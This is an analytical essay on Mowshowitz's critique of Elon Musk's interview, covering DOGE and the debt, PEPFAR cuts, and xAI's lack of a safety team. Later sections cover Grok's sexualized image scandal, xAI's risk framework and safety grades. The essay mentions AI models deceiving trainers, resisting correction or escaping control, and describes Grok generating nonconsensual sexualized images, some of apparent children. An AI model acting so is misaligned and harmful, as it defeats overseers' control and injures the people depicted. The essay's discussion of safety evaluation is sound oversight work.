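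So Mowshowitz's arithmetic is right whether or not AI transforms the economy. His argument depends on DOGE having had little chance of saving much more. Before the 2024 election, Musk talked of cutting at least $2 trillion, which would have eliminated the deficit if he meant per year. But $2 trillion is more than Congress spends each year on the military and everything else outside interest and benefit programs.

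Musk's claim that nothing except AI and robots can solve the debt is wrong too. On the same assumptions, Congress could hold the debt at 100% of GDP with tax increases or spending cuts worth about 2% of GDP, or $650 billion a year, though these would be very unpopular.

AI might also help less than the last row of the table suggests. Fast growth tends to push up interest rates, and if they eventually rose by as much as growth did, most of the benefit would disappear. Musk has predicted that AI will cause deflation because output will grow faster than the supply of money. Fortune points out that deflation would make the debt harder to bear. If output grew by 10% a year while prices fell by 5.5%, the dollar value of output would rise by only about 4% a year, and the debt would still reach 120%. The Federal Reserve could try to prevent deflation by creating more money.

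Patel asked why Musk hadn't tackled the obstacles he complained about, such as tariffs on components and slow permits. In Musk's view, removing them would bring AI and growth sooner, and judging by the table, that would be worth much more than the cuts. Musk replied, "I'm not the president." He has a point, because he argued publicly against Trump's tariffs in 2025 and lost. Mowshowitz assumes Musk could have used his influence on something more valuable, but he doesn't name anything, and Trump may have been willing to let Musk act freely only on budget cuts.

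Musk did oppose one measure large enough to affect the debt. In mid-2025 he fell out with Trump partly over a tax and spending bill that the Congressional Budget Office expected to add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years, more than five times the generous estimate of DOGE's savings. Mowshowitz notes that the interviewers didn't ask about it.

### PEPFAR

Mowshowitz accuses Musk of "feeding PEPFAR into a wood chipper". He is adapting Musk's February 2025 boast about what he had done to USAID, the American aid agency that ran much of PEPFAR. Musk shares responsibility with Trump, who ordered the freeze on foreign aid, and with the State Department, which decided what could continue.

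*What We Know from the Latest PEPFAR Data* (Kates, Rouw and Nandakumar, 2026) compares the program's results for July to September 2025 with those for the same months of 2024.

| People served by PEPFAR | July–September 2024 | July–September 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| On HIV treatment | 20.4 million | 20.3 million | about the same |
| Starting treatment | 463,500 | 389,100 | −16% |
| Tested for HIV | 23.7 million | 19.6 million | −17% |
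| Starting preventive drugs | 659,400 | 388,000 | −41% |
| Orphans, vulnerable children and their families | 6.5 million | 1.7 million | −74% |

The wood chipper therefore fairly describes what happened to some prevention and family services, but not to treatment, which most patients kept. The data are incomplete because the State Department did not release results for the first nine months of the fiscal year and made reporting on the children's program optional, so part of that program's decline may reflect missing reports.

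*US actions harm global efforts to prevent and treat HIV* (Ungar, 2026) reports on a survey by the AIDS research foundation amfAR, which found that terminated awards had closed more than 1,700 clinics and other sites and eliminated more than 16,000 full-time jobs. Only 166 groups answered, nearly a quarter of those that amfAR contacted. The survey could understate or overstate the losses, because the worst-hit groups may have been less likely to reply, and so may those that kept their funding.

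It is too early to count the deaths from the cuts to HIV aid. In March 2025 a modeling study in *The Lancet HIV* estimated that ending PEPFAR, together with cuts by other donors, could cause between 0.8 and 2.9 million extra deaths by 2030. The government kept most treatment going, so that scenario has not happened. In *Global HIV response falters as reemergence looms* (2026), UNAIDS estimates that 570,000 people died of AIDS in 2025 and reports that deaths and new infections are at their lowest in more than 30 years. But HIV usually takes years to kill an untreated adult, and UNAIDS expects the full effects of the cuts to appear over the next few years. Children are at greater risk, since about half of infected infants die before age two without treatment. The HIV magazine POZ reports that 14% fewer children received treatment through PEPFAR in 2025 than in 2024.

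Donor governments' spending on HIV fell by 25% in 2025, according to POZ. Total resources fell by only 6% because some affected countries spent more of their own money, The Financial Express reports.

PEPFAR cost about $6.5 billion a year, or 0.02% of American output. Closing it would lower the debt ratio after ten years by 0.2 percentage points, which would delay its rise by about five weeks. This is the strongest evidence for Mowshowitz's view of DOGE, though he mentions PEPFAR only in passing and gives no figures. Musk told Patel that when the government cuts off fraudsters, they invent heart-wrenching stories, such as "You're killing baby pandas." Mowshowitz exaggerates a little when he says that Musk dismissed everyone who complained as a fraudster, because Musk was talking about people who really were committing fraud. But Musk never acknowledged that some of the stories might be true.

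### Government as the biggest danger

Later in the interview, Musk said that "maybe the biggest danger of AI and robotics going wrong is government". He described government as the biggest corporation, with a monopoly on violence, and worried that it could use AI and robots to suppress the population. Mowshowitz objects that this fear makes no sense alongside a belief that AI is "most definitely going to take over", because if humans lose control, as Musk had said earlier they would, governments will lose it too.

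The two beliefs fit together if the danger from government comes first. Until AI escapes control, it will presumably obey whoever runs it. A dictator could then replace soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, with robots that would obey. A government that controlled AI could also choose the values of the AI that eventually takes over, and Musk thinks humanity's future will depend on those values. So he could reasonably fear government most during the next few years. He didn't make this argument, and said only that the endpoint is easier to predict than the path to it.

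The word "biggest" is harder to defend, though Musk did qualify it with "maybe". A government would have to do something terrible, or be very likely to do it, to outweigh the 10–20% chance of human extinction that he didn't dispute.

Musk's remedy is limited government, with the courts, Congress and the president checking one another. This would help against oppression, but a government needs considerable power to inspect AI companies or enforce an international ban on superintelligence. Weakening it could make oppression, Musk's greatest fear, less likely while increasing the danger from superintelligence that most worries Mowshowitz.

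DOGE did little to limit the government's ability to spy on its citizens. Ending HIV programs and office leases doesn't make surveillance harder. In April 2025 Wired and CNN reported that DOGE staff were combining records from several agencies into a database for immigration enforcement, which would make surveillance easier.

### Limits on what governments may do with Musk's products

Patel asked whether Grok should be able to refuse a military order, and suggested that Musk write a policy on what governments may not do with Optimus. Musk replied that if politicians pass a law and can enforce it, a company can hardly disobey. Patel replied that the limits would at some point have to come from Musk, because the government already depends on SpaceX. "You think I'll be the boss of the government?" Musk asked. He promised to do his best for humanity with whatever he controls, but didn't name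 any use he would forbid.

Companies do set such limits, and they can lose customers over them. About three weeks after the interview, the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, which had refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Axios reported that xAI had accepted the Pentagon's standard, which permits any lawful use. Accepting that standard fits what Musk told Patel about obeying the law, but it gives no protection against the government he says he fears, since an oppressive government can change the law.

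Musk has also restricted governments on his own authority. In 2022 he refused a Ukrainian request to switch on Starlink near Crimea for a drone attack on Russian ships. During his quarrel with Trump in June 2025, he announced that SpaceX would retire Dragon, the capsule NASA relied on to take astronauts to the space station, then reversed the decision within hours. Patel was therefore right that Musk already has this kind of power. With a written policy, everyone would at least know in advance how he meant to use it.

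The Substack reader who saw the lunar launcher as a bid for sole control of civilization took the point much further. The reader wrote that Mowshowitz had judged each of Musk's businesses separately, but that together they cover launch, communications, physical labor, intelligence, chips and energy: "One person, every bottleneck." The reader concluded that Musk is doing this deliberately, and that his plan depends more on controlling physical bottlenecks than on aligned AI.

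So far Musk controls only some of the things on the reader's list. SpaceX dominates launch and satellite internet, but Grok trails its rivals, the TeraFab is unfinished, and China makes far more robots and solar panels than Tesla does. Owning a chip factory doesn't give anyone control while TSMC and Samsung sell chips to everyone else. An ordinary explanation for the pattern is that Musk starts making things when he can't buy enough of them. Still, the risk doesn't depend on his motives. If SpaceX combined with Tesla as well as xAI, nearly everything on the list would be inside one company.

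Musk's reason for fearing government applies to that company too. If obedient AI and robots would be dangerous in a president's hands before AI escapes control, they would also be dangerous in an owner's. Musk told Patel that corporations have "better morality than the government", but offered no evidence. Competitors, courts and police restrain most companies, but those restraints weaken as a company gains physical power. The East India Company had an army of about 260,000 men in 1803, roughly twice the size of Britain's, and used it to conquer much of India.

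In October 2025 Musk told Tesla's investors that he wouldn't be comfortable building a "robot army" unless he had a strong influence over it. He wanted enough votes for that, but not so many that shareholders couldn't fire him if he went insane. That safeguard is more definite than any he offered Patel, but it works only if Tesla's shareholders object to what he does with the robots.

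## Whether xAI needs a safety team

The argument about safety staff comes from the postscript to Mowshowitz's commentary, not from the interview. It started eight days after the interview came out, when the technology site The Verge published Field's *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (2026). Two of xAI's cofounders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, had just announced they were leaving, and only half of the original twelve remained. Nolan's *X-odus* (2026) reports that at least six other researchers had left in the previous few weeks, and that Ba had led safety as well as research. Norman Mu, who had led a safety team, and Vincent Stark, the head of product safety, had left too.

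Some of the departures from xAI were ordinary. People often leave after a merger, and Musk said he had let some go in a reorganization. Mowshowitz points out that xAI's staff had just received SpaceX stock, which made leaving easier. He is worried that nobody at xAI seems to work on safety anymore, though he isn't very worried about the cofounders.

### Two former employees

Field interviewed two former employees who requested anonymity. One, who left in early 2026, said that "safety is a dead org at xAI". He said the company had let its safety team go, and that little review remained beyond basic filters for material such as child sexual abuse imagery. The other, who left before the reorganization, said engineers sent changes straight to the public product, and that for a long time no human reviewed them. He also said Musk sees safety as a form of censorship and was therefore trying to make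 Grok "more unhinged".

Each of these claims has only one source. The second man made the most damaging ones, about missing reviews and Musk's motives. The phrase "for a long time" suggests that xAI may have added some review later. The best evidence in the article is the organization chart that Musk posted, which shows no safety team.

Other evidence makes the two men easier to believe. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said an employee had changed Grok's instructions and bypassed the company's code review. *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (Zeff and Dave, 2026) reports that SpaceX also sells an "Unhinged" mode with fewer safety filters, and warned investors about it in the filing.

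Devin Kim, an engineer, has since made similar accusations under his own name. He joined xAI in 2024 and sued it and SpaceX in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). He says that Ba, his supervisor, rejected the safeguards he wanted and fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety. In October 2026 he told the New York City Council that his boss had called safety work useless because AI would kill everyone anyway. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) reports that a SpaceX manager at the hearing said she didn't know about his dismissal.

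Kim wants damages and now runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns about the risks of AI, so he has reasons to tell the story this way. But his account is more favorable to Musk than that of Field's second source. Kim says in his lawsuit that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba ignored Musk. If that is true, a single manager could block what the owner wanted, which is hard to reconcile with the defense Musk gave in February.

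### "Everyone's job is safety"

Mowshowitz posted some of Field's quotes on X without comment, and Musk replied that xAI had no safety team because "everyone's job is safety". He said the company didn't want a "fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders", and added that Tesla makes the safest car and SpaceX flies the safest rocket, both without a safety team.

Mowshowitz agrees that safety should be everyone's job, but says the same is true of security, recruiting, testing and cost control, and companies still employ people to do those things full time. He also wonders whether Musk was admitting that xAI's old safety department had been fake.

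The safety department did some real work. In a farewell post, Mu listed xAI's first risk framework, its first model cards (reports on how a model performed in testing) and several rounds of safety training for Grok. Musk may be right that the department had little power, though. The Washington Post reported in February that only two or three people had worked on safety at xAI for most of 2025, compared with dozens at its rivals. But Musk ran the company and could have given the department more staff and authority.

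"Fake" was also a risky word for him to use. Since January 2026, a California law has prohibited AI companies from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risks, and xAI had published a framework under that law six weeks earlier.

### Safety staff at Tesla and SpaceX

Musk is wrong about staffing in both of his examples. Mowshowitz points to Tesla's Environmental, Health & Safety team, but teams with that name mainly protect factory workers, so it is weak evidence against a claim about cars. He could have cited Tesla's crash laboratory, where specialist engineers work on protecting a car's occupants. The employees who rode in the front seats of Tesla's first robotaxis also had the title "safety monitor".

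His claim that SpaceX has a flight safety team and a mission assurance team is better supported. In 2021 SpaceX made Bill Gerstenmaier, who used to run human spaceflight at NASA, its vice president for build and flight reliability. SpaceX also couldn't legally launch Starship without safety staff, because the federal rules for its license require a "safety organization" that includes a safety official, who can examine anything that affects public safety and take concerns directly to the mission director.

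Musk is more accurate about results. Dragon had carried people about 20 times by February 2026 without a death. When NASA lost confidence in the thrusters on Boeing's rival capsule in 2024, it brought that capsule back empty and sent its two astronauts home on a Dragon. But SpaceX didn't achieve this record by leaving safety to everyone. NASA's own specialists reviewed Dragon for years before it carried a crew. After a Dragon capsule exploded during a ground test in April 2019, SpaceX and NASA traced the explosion to a leaking valve and fixed the design before anyone flew in it.

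SpaceX's factories and launch sites come closer to Musk's description, and their record is worse. In 2023 Reuters documented at least 600 previously unreported injuries there, including amputations and one death, according to Claims Journal. Some employees blamed a lax safety culture. One former welder told Reuters that SpaceX let workers decide for themselves what was safe, which in practice meant nobody was accountable. SpaceX has defended its record and says it trains workers extensively.

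### Is Tesla the safest car?

Mowshowitz argues that Tesla isn't the safest car, citing answers from Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, which all picked Mazda, and Claude, which picked Volvo. This is weak evidence, because chatbot answers mostly repeat what reviewers have written and could use any definition of "safest".

Tesla does very well in official crash tests. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, has given all four of Tesla's main models five stars, its top rating. In 2022 the Model Y scored 97% for protecting adults in tests by Euro NCAP, the European program. But these tests can't show which car is safest. When Tesla claimed in 2018 that the Model 3 had the lowest probability of injury of any car NHTSA had ever tested, the agency objected that it doesn't rank cars within the five-star group. Frontal crash results are also comparable only between cars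 of similar weight.

Tesla's record looks much worse when measured by fatal accidents on the road. In 2024 the car-search company iSeeCars combined federal records of fatal crashes with its own estimates of how far cars had traveled. It calculated 5.6 fatal accidents per billion miles for Tesla, the highest of any brand and twice the average of 2.8. Tesla disputed the result, and the rate would be too high if iSeeCars underestimated mileage. The rate also depends on who drives the cars and how fast, so a car that protects people well in a crash can still have a poor record. Mowshowitz's verdict that Tesla's record is fine but clearly not the best is reasonable given the tests, though perhaps generous given the road data.

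### What safety staff do at an AI company

Safety staff do different work from the engineers who build a product. The engineers mainly want to know whether it does what customers ask, while safety staff try to find out what it could do if someone misused it or if it pursued the wrong goal.

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. A product engineer might ask the public version a few dangerous questions, see it refuse and move on. A safety group would start with a copy trained not to refuse, because refusals hide what the model can do. The group would give it tools and many attempts, since a real attacker would keep trying. It might then run an "uplift" trial, in which some novices plan a task with the model's help and others with only a search engine. If the model helped a lot, the group would design safeguards, hire people to try to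 break them, and advise against release until the safeguards held.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on this kind of work, on how they monitor the models they use internally, and on whether outsiders review their tests. A safety team doesn't guarantee that a company does all of it. None of the nine companies in the index had run uplift trials on the flagship models the index examined.

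Product engineers also get misleading feedback. Customers complain when a chatbot refuses a harmless request, but nobody complains when it gives them useful advice on poisoning someone. A model that deceives its trainers may also cause harm inside the company before it has any customers. A team that learns mainly from complaints will therefore tend to loosen safeguards and will miss some of the worst problems. Even if the engineers are conscientious, they are much more likely to get credit for releasing a model than for delaying it.

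### The best case for Musk's model

Musk's view has respectable support in engineering. Toyota let any worker on its assembly line pull a cord to stop production, and it made better cars than rivals who relied on inspectors at the end of the line. Many software companies expect the engineers who write a program to keep it running, because people take more care when a failure will wake them at night. SpaceX makes one engineer responsible for a part from design to flight. A separate safety department can lead everyone else to assume that safety isn't their job.

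Safety departments can also be as powerless as Musk says. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, a presidential commission called one chapter of its report "The Silent Safety Program". The night before the launch, engineers had argued by telephone about whether the cold would damage the boosters' rubber seals, and nobody had thought to invite a safety representative. Investigators found similar weaknesses at NASA after it lost *Columbia* in 2003. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control superintelligence, reportedly didn't provide it, and dissolved the team in 2024.

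But if a department is fake because it has no power, the obvious remedy is to give it power. The *Columbia* investigators recommended a technical authority independent of the people responsible for the schedule, and didn't tell NASA to abolish its safety office.

Toyota's method also works only if workers can see the fault. A worker notices a door that doesn't fit, but an engineer improving Grok's voice has no way of noticing that the model has become better at virology, so someone has to look for that specifically. The most defensible version of Musk's approach would make every engineer responsible for safety and also employ a few specialists who can stop a release, which is roughly what SpaceX does with rockets.

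### Love, hate and urgency

Musk said in the interview that he loves employees who deliver and hates those who don't, and that he tries to maintain what he calls a maniacal sense of urgency. Mowshowitz accepts that this way of managing people gets results and can be a key part of very large successes. He also says he wouldn't want to work for such a person, that others shouldn't trust one, and that the method will "poison your epistemic environment", meaning that the boss stops hearing the truth.

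Mowshowitz fears that this way of working is especially dangerous for AI. Rushed deadlines are one reason to agree with him, and the pressure not to raise problems is another. Field's second source said that people survive at xAI "by shutting up and doing what Elon wants". A safety problem usually delays a product. If the boss loves those who deliver and hates those who don't, an employee who finds a problem has a strong reason to keep quiet or to hope that somebody else will report it.

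Musk knows that managers hide things from him. In what he calls skip-level meetings, he hears from the people who report to his direct subordinates, and he doesn't let anyone prepare, because otherwise he would get "glazed", or flattered. Mowshowitz likes this idea but thinks it would be hard to keep up. The meetings should catch the sort of problem Kim describes in his lawsuit, where a manager keeps an employee's warning from reaching the owner. Kim says he lost his job before the company's leaders could hear him.

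Urgency is also less dangerous with rockets than with AI. SpaceX learned a good deal from its early explosions, and it can blow up an empty Starship and try again. AI companies learn from small failures too, but they might not get a second attempt if a very capable model escaped their control.

### The Grok images

At the end of December 2025, users of X found that Grok would edit photographs of real people to undress them. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from one week. Computer Weekly reports that the group found 53% of the images of people showed them in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, around 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

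A tester with one photograph and no expert knowledge could have found this problem in minutes, so it is a failure of what Mowshowitz calls "mundane" safety. Field's first source attributed Grok's turn toward sexual content partly to the loss of the safety team. CNN reported in January, citing a person familiar with the matter, that shortly before the scandal Musk had complained to staff about restrictions on Grok's image generator. CNN's source could be one of the people Field interviewed, so the reports may not be independent. If the reports are accurate, more safety staff would have helped only if they could have overruled Musk or changed his mind.

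RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* reports that X limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers and said it would block such images in places where they are illegal. By then regulators had stepped in. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January. Ofcom's *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act* shows that it had issued no notice that X or xAI had broken the law when it answered a records request in February. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Britain's data protection regulator also began an inquiry, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, and Ireland's did so in February, The Jerusalem Post reports. The European Commission and California's attorney general opened inquiries too.

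The scandal was expensive for SpaceX, which was about to sell shares. The company warned investors that it could lose access to some markets because of the investigations, according to Satter, Wang and Dastin. Zeff and Dave report that it also set aside more than $500 million for possible losses from lawsuits, partly because of complaints about the images. That money could have employed a large safety team for years.

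### xAI's rules and its grades

On paper, xAI has had a plan for managing risk since February 2025, when it published a draft that applied only to models it hadn't started developing (xAI, 2025). It promised an update within three months but took six. The August 2025 version set numerical limits. For example, xAI would accept the risk of losing control of Grok only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will lie under pressure. That limit was lax, but outsiders could check whether Grok had met it. At the end of December, xAI revised the document again to comply with the California law.

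The version that xAI (2026) issued on 30 June is broader. It covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and requires testing before a model's public release. But it has no numerical limits. It allows a release only if the risks are "acceptable", and xAI doesn't say who decides that. It also doesn't mention a safety team. Instead, xAI assigns unnamed "risk owners" to reduce particular risks and watch for incidents. This is Musk's idea in formal language. It could work if the owners had enough time and could stop a release, but the two-sentence section on governance doesn't cover either point.

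Outside graders think xAI has got worse on safety since the merger. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, had a panel of seven experts grade the company in July 2026. The institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gives the earlier grades. Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, so it has no obvious grudge against him.

| Area | xAI, December 2025 | xAI, July 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
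|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | D− | C+ |
| Current harms | F | F | B− |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | D | B− |
| Existential safety | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | D | F | B |
| Information sharing | C | D | B+ |
| Overall | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | C+ (2.66) |

xAI fell from fourth place out of eight companies to seventh out of nine. The Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" and said that xAI had no procedure connecting its risk limits to decisions about releasing a model. The grades have weaknesses. They rely mainly on public information, and xAI didn't answer the survey, so the panel may have missed work that the company keeps private. The institute also added two new measures, on safety incidents and military use, and stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before xAI's latest framework appeared. That framework partly answers the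 complaint about releases. It doesn't answer the one about staff.

In March Musk wrote that xAI "wasn't built right" the first time and was being rebuilt (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*). By the end of that month, all 11 people he had recruited as cofounders had reportedly left (The Next Web, 2026, *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company*). Musk could have set up a stronger safety group during the rebuilding, but neither the index nor the June framework shows one.

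Some people at the company are clearly doing safety work. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that SpaceX released Grok 4.7 in September and said it had set records on two tests of how well a model blocks malicious requests, one for biology and one for cybersecurity. This is the best evidence for Musk since the argument began, because it suggests that engineers without a visible safety department can build good safeguards against misuse. But the tests measure only refusals, not whether Grok would deceive its makers or resist correction, which would matter in the superintelligence that Musk himself worries about.

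That same month he called the danger of AI "very significant at this point" (Legum 2026, *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*). His reason was that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI were saying their own models were dangerous. Those companies employ people to look for such dangers, which is a good argument for xAI to do the same.

### Amanda Askell and a stake in the future

The postscript ends with a quarrel about who should shape an AI's values. After *The Wall Street Journal* profiled Askell, the main author of Claude's constitution, Musk wrote on X that people without children "lack a stake in the future". Her former husband, the philosopher William MacAskill, had offered to help write a constitution for Grok. Musk said MacAskill had preached about falling birth rates for a decade without having a child, and that hypocrites shouldn't write constitutions.

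Askell replied that she intends to have children but already has a strong personal stake because she cares about people thriving even if they aren't related to her. The writer Cate Hall called Musk's view "morally repulsive". Musk then argued that parents love their children more than their own lives and that there is "no chance" they will fall in love with an AI instead. Mowshowitz agrees that having children probably helps people care about the future, but says that many parents plainly don't behave as Musk describes, and that some have already fallen in love with an AI.

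Mowshowitz finds the attack "even more unhinged" because Musk expects a mostly non-human future and is "not all that torn up about it". Given that expectation, it seems odd to demand that the people shaping AI have human descendants. Mowshowitz's criticism is only partly right, because Musk does want humans to survive, and a parent might well try harder to make sure they do.

Musk's own choices are a better argument against him. He has at least 14 children, so by his own test hardly anyone has a larger stake in the future. Yet he is building AI that he accepts could end humanity.
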